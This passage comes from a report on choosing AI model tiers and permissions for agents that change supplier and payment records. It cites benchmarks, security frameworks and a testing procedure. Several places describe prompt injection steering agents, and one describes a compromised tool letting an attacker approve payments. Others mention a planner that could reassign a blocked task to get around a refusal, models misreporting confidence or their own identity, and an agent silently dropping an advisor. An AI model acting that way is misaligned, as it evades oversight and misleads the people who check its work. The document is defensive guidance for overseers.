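The average cost of past errors is a poor estimate of $h$ when a few errors cause most of the loss. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 undetected phone-number errors cost $3 in wasted calls, while one leads a clerk to confirm a fraudster's account and costs the company $50,000. The true average is about $53, well above the $24 threshold. But the small model makes 40 undetected errors a month, so there is a 62% chance that the first year passes without a fraud. The company would then calculate an average of $3 and keep the small model.

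*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) estimates the cost of an error by multiplying a rare loss by the chance that an error leads to it. For medical diagnosis, it puts a malpractice payout at about $500,000 and the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit at about 1 in 1,500, which gives $333 per error. This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. For the supplier system, the same method would multiply a typical diverted payment by the chance that a wrong phone number leads to one. Both numbers would be rough, but the estimate would at least include the fraud.

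The company should also price different kinds of error separately. Suppose a mistyped phone number costs $2 to sort out, and a change to the wrong supplier's record costs $200:

| | Mistyped numbers | Wrong supplier | Total errors | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 390 | 10 | 400 | $2,780 |
| Large model | 85 | 15 | 100 | $3,170 |

Here the large model makes a quarter as many errors, but they cost more.

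Models can differ sharply on one kind of error. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Switching from Sonnet to Opus would have prevented these duplicate payments, but so would software that compares each payment with earlier receipts.

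An average score can understate how much money goes to poor answers. On 76 financial research questions in the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available marks on average. When each question was weighted by what the answer cost to produce, it missed 65.5%, because it tended to spend the most on the questions it answered worst. All 12 models did worse by this measure.

These weights don't include what a wrong answer costs the client, so the benchmark's "waste" doesn't measure harm. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest estimated waste per $100, and GPT-6 Luna had the highest. But Luna's whole run cost about 2.6 cents per research question, while Fable's wasted share alone was about 87 cents. Fable is worth using over Luna only if its better answers save the client more than the extra cost. The benchmark used one scored run per model and task, and BlockRun, which developed it, also runs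 the service the agents used to call the models.

### The case for always paying for the strongest model

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model, because errors cost far more than model calls. They compared six models on difficult maths questions. When waiting cost nothing, models that reason before answering were better value once an error cost more than $0.01. When waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10 per error.

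They also found that a single large model often beat a cascade that started with a smaller one, once an error cost as little as $0.10. One exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which did better than the large model alone at error costs of up to $10,000, even though Llama did comparatively poorly by itself. A cascade's performance depends on how well it detects when its first model is unsure, as well as on how often that model is right.

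The supplier figures partly support their conclusion, since a threshold of $2.40 is low for a business record. But the argument depends on the most powerful model making the fewest costly errors when it changes records, and maths questions with known answers are a poor test of that. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### An invoice test in which the premium setup came last

In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, Teo reports a test in which the most expensive setup did worst. Teo and a co-author at MIT built agents that investigate and resolve errors in supplier invoices, and pass a case to a person when they can't resolve it. MIT's student profile *Rui Yang Teo* describes the project as a master's capstone on accounts payable at a Fortune 100 healthcare company.

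They ran four configurations on the same 44 invoices:

| Configuration | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Strongest reasoning model, premium document reader | 91% resolved without human help |
| Budget models | 95% resolved |
| Mid-tier models | 100% resolved |
| Strongest reasoning model, cheaper document reader | About 68% more computation per invoice |

The last configuration used more computation because the reasoning model had to clean up badly extracted text before it could start on the invoice. A company that compared only the prices of the two document readers would have expected a saving. The researchers also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor could send work back. The supervised design was slower and used more computation, but it resolved the same invoices.

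The sample is too small to rank the models. The scores of 91% and 100% correspond to 40 and 44 of the 44 invoices, so the premium and mid-tier setups differed on four cases. If they were equally good, all four would favour the same setup 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125 in a paired exact test). Teo calls the sample small and doesn't present the results as a final ranking. The article doesn't name the models or give the cost per invoice.

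All the failures came in one task, deciding whether two invoices were duplicates under five competing rules. Teo says the strongest model hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged. If hedging sends the invoice to a clerk, it takes a few minutes of the clerk's time, while a confident wrong answer can mean paying a supplier twice. The mid-tier setup didn't need that caution on these 44 invoices, which contained clearly defined errors, but on ambiguous invoices the setup that resolves fewer cases by itself could still be cheaper.

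## Assigning a model and permissions to each role

A cost comparison assumes that a role's permissions are fixed. But if the company lets the bank-detail changer only draft changes, each of its errors costs much less, and a cheaper model may become the better choice. The company therefore has to choose the model and the permissions together. Advisers tend to start with the strongest model, the cheapest adequate model, or the permissions.

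### Three positions

OpenClaw's rule is to use the strongest current model for any agent with tools. This suits its users' agents, which may be able to run commands and reach files on the user's own machine. Newer models usually resist hidden instructions better than older ones from the same developer, which partly supports the rule. The evidence on honest mistakes supports it less, since Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 broke prohibitions about equally often in Salesforce's customer-record test. OpenClaw also warns that attackers who adapt to leading defences have beaten them more than 80% of the time.

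Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends the cheapest model of acceptable quality. It estimates that running every task on the largest model costs about ten times as much for work that smaller models do correctly. AWS compares models by cost per correct response. Like a single accuracy score, this measure has the weakness of counting a needless refusal the same as a change to the wrong record.

The remaining position is to set permissions by the damage a role could do, regardless of its model. The database then rejects a forbidden command from any model, including one the company adopts later. But an agent allowed to change phone numbers can still enter a wrong one, and permissions don't help with a role that causes harm without changing any records.

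Applied alone to the supplier system, the three positions give different answers:

| Position | Contact-detail updater | Bank-detail changer | Record matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model for any agent with tools | Top tier for a simple job | Top tier, perhaps with live writes | Top tier for every invoice, even those that software can match |
| Cheapest model that passes | Cheap tier | Cheap tier, perhaps with live writes | Cheap tier, if it is 99% accurate overall |
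| Permissions by possible damage | Live writes within limits | Drafts only | Any model, since it writes nothing |

Each position is wrong about at least one role. The positions in the first two rows still allow a live write that can send money to a stranger. The position in the last row doesn't account for the matcher, whose mistakes lead to changes that look correct but are made to the wrong record.

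A company can give a good enough model wider permissions when it can measure the model's error rate on the kind of change involved. This is feasible for hundreds of contact updates a day. With only a few bank changes a week, no practical test could show that any model is reliable enough, so the permissions have to stay narrow.

The positions are otherwise compatible. The possible damage determines what a role may do, and testing identifies the cheapest model that is reliable enough within those limits. A strong, recent model is a sensible starting point when a role reads text from outsiders or the company has few test cases.

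### What the published frameworks cover

Most official guidance is about permissions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, uses "excessive agency" to mean a weakness that lets an agent do damage after its model produces a bad output. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* includes a poorly performing model and prompt injection among the triggers, but it lists the root causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In one of its examples, a tool meant only to read a database connects through an account that can also update, insert and delete. A better model would send fewer bad commands through that account, but any it did send could still change the database.

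OWASP recommends that the system receiving a request check whether it is authorised, instead of relying on the model to decide what it may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns against treating a valid credential as proof that an action is authorised.

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), states that "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." It gives an example similar to the supplier system. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves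 payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the agent that changes bank details, and probably most work on patient records. But their guidance also describes approvals for high-stakes actions, so the agencies seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

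#### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change data or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. A single agent that read suppliers' emails and updated their records would have all three. If a separate agent read the emails and passed on only fixed fields, the agent updating the records would have only two.

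Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models, so its rule makes no exception for strong ones. The rule covers only prompt injection, and Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems it doesn't address. A system can therefore follow the rule and still store a genuine phone number in the wrong record.

#### Singapore and NIST

Singapore's technology and media regulator gives the most detailed list of risk factors. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sorts them into two groups:

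| Raises the possible harm | Raises the chance of an error |
|---|---|
| A task with little tolerance for error | More autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | A more complex task |
| Access to external systems | More exposure to external systems |
| Permission to write as well as read | |
| Changes that are hard to reverse | |

The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Smith's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* (2026) reports that one of NIST's centres asked in February for comments on how identity and access rules should apply to agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises replies to a NIST request for information, in which Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Some of these companies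 sell security products, but their argument matches the database experiments.

#### The missing advice on model tier

OWASP, Meta, the cyber agencies and IMDA don't say which tier of model a role should use. IMDA notes that an agent can run on a small or a large model, but its list of risk factors, which it says is incomplete, doesn't include the model's ability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents across model changes, but don't say how good the model must be.

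A company needs a procedure for choosing both a model and its permissions. It could follow all four frameworks and still give the record matcher a model that gets half of the difficult invoices wrong, and it could follow AWS's guides to choosing a model without considering what the model can change.

### A decision procedure

For each role, the company can work through these steps:

1. List the role's effective permissions and remove those its task doesn't need.
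2. Sort the remaining writes into the four classes and set an error limit for each.
3. Test models on the role's cases, starting with the cheapest, and take the first one whose upper bound on harmful changes is within the limit. If the role reads outside text, the model must also pass the attack cases.
4. If no model passes, narrow the permission, for example by delaying the change or restricting it to simple cases. Then set a new limit and test again.
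5. If the company can't narrow the permission enough, let the role only draft changes and have a person approve each one.
6. Record the model, its settings and the permissions as a single approved combination.

Removing permissions comes before testing because it changes what needs testing. If a role can't delete anything, there is no need to run thousands of trials to check that it won't delete something by mistake.

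The error limit depends on how many wrong changes the company can accept. Suppose a role makes $N$ changes a month, checks catch a share $d$ of the wrong ones in time, and the company accepts $A$ uncaught wrong changes a month. The limit is

$$e_{\max} = \frac{A}{N(1-d)}$$

If the test produces no harmful changes, the company needs about $3/e_{\max}$ independent trials to support that limit with 95% confidence. With invented figures for three of the supplier roles:

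| | Contact-detail updater | Duplicate merger | Bank-detail changer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 8,000 a month | 200 a month | 5 a week |
| Uncaught wrong changes the company accepts | 40 a month | 1 a year | 1 in ten years |
| Share caught in time | None | 80% | None |
| Error limit | 0.5% | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| Clean trials needed | 600 | 1,440 | 7,800 |
| Time to collect that many cases | Two working days | Seven months | 30 years |

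The last line often determines the permission. The company can test a model for contact updates within a week. For merges, it can start with a clerk approving each one and consider removing that approval after seven months of good results. This is one way to follow the cyber agencies' advice to increase an agent's independence gradually. The bank-detail changer needs approval permanently, because testing it would take 30 years of requests.

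The limit applies to the finished change, so it covers the combined errors of every role that contributed to it. When errors are rare, their rates roughly add up. If the reader misreads 0.1% of documents and the matcher chooses the wrong supplier 0.3% of the time, only 0.1 percentage points of the 0.5% limit remain for the updater. If the updater's error rate is 0.1%, halving the matcher's error rate would prevent more errors than making the updater perfect.

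### The six supplier roles

The procedure could lead to these assignments. The tiers are starting points for testing, and the company would replace them if its results differed.

| Role | Model tier | Permissions | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Middle | Assigns tasks through a fixed form; reads no email and can't approve changes | None for its plans | It writes nothing but can start any write |
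| Invoice reader | Whichever tier best resists hidden instructions in the company's tests | Reads outside documents; fills in fixed fields and draft invoices | A clerk approves invoice entries | Anyone can send it text |
| Record matcher | None for exact matches; top for the rest | Reads supplier records; returns a number or "no match" | A clerk decides when the document doesn't settle the match | Its mistakes put correct details in the wrong record |
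| Contact-detail updater | Cheapest that passes | Changes three fields of one record, with history and a daily cap | None for ordinary changes | The company can test it thoroughly and reverse its changes |
| Bank-detail changer | Cheapest that drafts accurately | Drafts a change while a request is open | A clerk approves after confirming with a trusted contact | A wrong payment may be permanent, and testing can't cover it |
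| Duplicate merger | Middle or top | Proposes merges; a separate job deletes records after 30 days | A clerk approves each merge at first | It has to read notes and judge unclear cases |

The most expensive model goes to a role that writes nothing, because only about 20 invoices in 1,000 reach it and later checks are unlikely to catch its errors. The bank-detail changer, which looks like the most dangerous role, may use a cheap model because the clerk's confirmation protects the money. At the prices in the earlier cost example, a model ten times as expensive would add less than a dollar a month for this role. The company can pay for one if it produces better drafts, but it should still require the clerk's approval.

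The updater may not need a model. Once the reader has filled in a valid form and the matcher has returned a supplier number, ordinary software can store a new phone number. A model is useful only for unclear requests, such as one that doesn't say whether a new address replaces the address of a supplier's head office or of one of its branches.

Phone numbers need one more rule because clerks use them to confirm bank account changes. The system could keep the old number for confirmations for 30 days after a change. That way, a fraudster who gets a false number stored can't immediately use it to approve a new account.

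### What an approver needs to see

An approval protects the records only if the clerk can see what will change, which Grigorev couldn't when he approved the Terraform deletion. For a bank-account change, the clerk's screen should show:

- the supplier's name and number
- the old and new account side by side
- the original request, not just the model's summary of it
- any recent changes to the supplier's phone number or email address
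- the confirmation still missing
- the date and amount of the next payment

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear instead of giving the reviewer long logs. The list above can fit on one screen if software fills it in from the database. The agent shouldn't write the summary that the clerk relies on, because a summary based on a misreading of the original request may still be convincing. After approval, the software should make the change with the values the clerk saw, and request approval again if any of those values has changed.

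#### Why reviewers tire

Reviewing every change takes a lot of time, and reviewers soon start clicking "approve" out of habit. A clerk who spent 30 seconds on each of 400 contact updates a day would spend three hours and 20 minutes reviewing them. At an error rate of 0.5%, two of the 400 would be wrong. A better model, with an error rate of 0.1%, would make two wrong changes in a five-day week.

IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. It considers this bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable. A model upgrade can therefore weaken the human check even if the approval rule stays the same. IMDA does not report how quickly this happens, so a company has to measure it on its own staff.

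The company could add 20 false drafts a month to the approval queue and use software to prevent them from running. A clerk who catches 18 has a measured detection rate of 90%, though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 68%. Several months of results would give a better estimate. If clerks start missing more, the company can send them fewer routine cases or rotate the work.

### Why a model's confidence is a weak trigger

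AWS suggests using a confidence score to trigger escalation, but the same model produces both the score and the error. If the record matcher mistakes Northfield's Hull branch for its Leeds branch because they share a name and a tax number, those shared details can also raise its confidence score.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the more general reason that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. A hidden instruction could also make the model report high confidence, since the score is just part of its output.

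A company can use its test results to check how useful the score is. Suppose the matcher chose the wrong supplier 50 times and gave 35 of those answers a score above 0.9. Escalating everything at or below 0.9 would catch only 15 of the 50 errors.

The cyber agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve. The manufacturer's software could escalate a case whenever:

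- more than one supplier fits the document
- the name and tax number point to different suppliers
- the old value on the form doesn't match the record
- a bank request follows a recent change of contact details
- a note on the record mentions a dispute or takeover

Low confidence can add cases to this list. High confidence shouldn't remove any.

### Why a stronger planner doesn't make a weak writer safe

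Putting the best model in charge does not necessarily prevent errors by the cheaper ones. If a perfect planner sends correct tasks to a writer that gets 2% of its changes wrong, 2% of the changes will still be wrong, because the planner usually receives information about a change only after the software has made it.

Adding more agents helps only if they look at different evidence. The cyber agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. If the matcher wrongly returns the Hull branch's number, two other agents that check the form will both approve it, because the form shows a valid supplier and a valid phone number. To catch the mistake, a checking agent has to open the original document and search the supplier records itself. Reading the document exposes the agent to any instruction in it, so the agent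 should have no write tools and return only "approve" or "reject".

A stronger planner can also create a new risk. If it can reassign a blocked task, it may find another role whose permissions allow the change. The company should specify which role may make each kind of change, so that the planner can't get around a refusal by reassigning the task.

### When the model changes and the permissions don't

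The approved combination of model and permissions can change after launch even if nobody changes the database account. AWS recommends storing the choice of model as a setting that software reads at run time, so that a company can adopt new models without redeploying the agent. But this also lets someone change the model behind a write tool without starting a permission review.

| What changes | How a different model can end up writing |
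|---|---|
| Version upgrade | A setting such as "latest" starts to point to a new release |
| Automatic routing | The router sends similar requests to different models |
| Fallback | A timeout moves the task to another model |
| Inherited settings | A role takes its model from the session that started it |

Some of the products and tests already discussed involve such changes. Claude Code's `opusplan` setting switches from Opus to Sonnet for editing, and Claude Code can drop an advisor without telling the user. In SABER, DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in more tasks than DeepSeek-V3, although both had the same access. None of these cases involved damage to business records.

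AWS considers it a mistake to assign fixed models without escalation, because they can waste money on easy tasks and fail on difficult ones. It doesn't account for the fact that, in a role that changes records, a fixed assignment lets the manufacturer know that the model in use is the one it tested. The manufacturer can still use a fallback model that has passed the same test, and it can let untested models prepare drafts.

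The software that calls the model can enforce each role's list of approved models. A provider's response normally includes the name of the model that produced it, so the software can check that name against the list before making a change. If the name isn't on the list, the software saves the change as a draft. It should take the name from the provider's response data, because the model's generated text can misidentify the model.

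A provider may also change how a model runs without changing its name. The company can check for this by running 50 fixed cases every day, which would usually reveal a large increase in harmful changes to records but often miss a small one. If the rate of harmful changes rose to 5%, each day's run would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If it rose only to 1%, the chance would be 39%.

### What to log and when to suspend writes

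For every requested change, including those that the software refuses, the log should contain:

- the role, its account and the permissions it had at the time
- the model requested, the model that answered, and any routing or fallback
- the effort setting and the versions of the prompt and tools
- the source document, the old value and the new value
- the rule that allowed the change, or the person who approved it and what they saw

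With this record, the company can find every change that a faulty model made, even if it used the model for only one afternoon. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying agents write access to the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model or fallback | The full test, including attacks and cases that check restraint |
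| New prompt or effort setting | The role's own cases and the whole chain it belongs to |
| Wider permission or new tool | The error limit, the role, and every role that can influence it |
| New source of outside text | The attack cases for every role that may receive the text |
| No known change | The daily cases, and a full test every few months |

The quality alarms in AWS's staged rollout may not detect a wrong phone number. A new model for a writing role should therefore start by drafting changes alongside the old one, so that a reviewer can compare the two drafts before either changes a record.

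Suspending writes doesn't have to stop the whole system. The company can remove the role's write permission and leave it able to read and draft. The cyber agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and the manufacturer could use these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An unapproved model answers a call for a writing role | That role can only draft until someone finds the cause |
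| An agent tries to use a password it found | Suspend its writes at once and replace the password |
| The nightly comparison finds a change that matches no task | Suspend the role and check its other recent changes |
| Clerks find seven or more wrong contact changes from one day | Suspend the updater and check the roles that feed it |
| Clerks miss more of the planted errors than the company allows | Reduce the number of changes sent for approval |

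The figure of seven comes from the 0.5% error limit. At that rate, 400 updates a day would contain two wrong changes on average, and seven or more would occur by chance on about one working day in 220, giving the company roughly one false alarm a year. The company should count errors by the day the agent made them, since clerks may discover several old mistakes at once.

Before restoring write access, the company should find the cause, repair the affected records and rerun the relevant tests.
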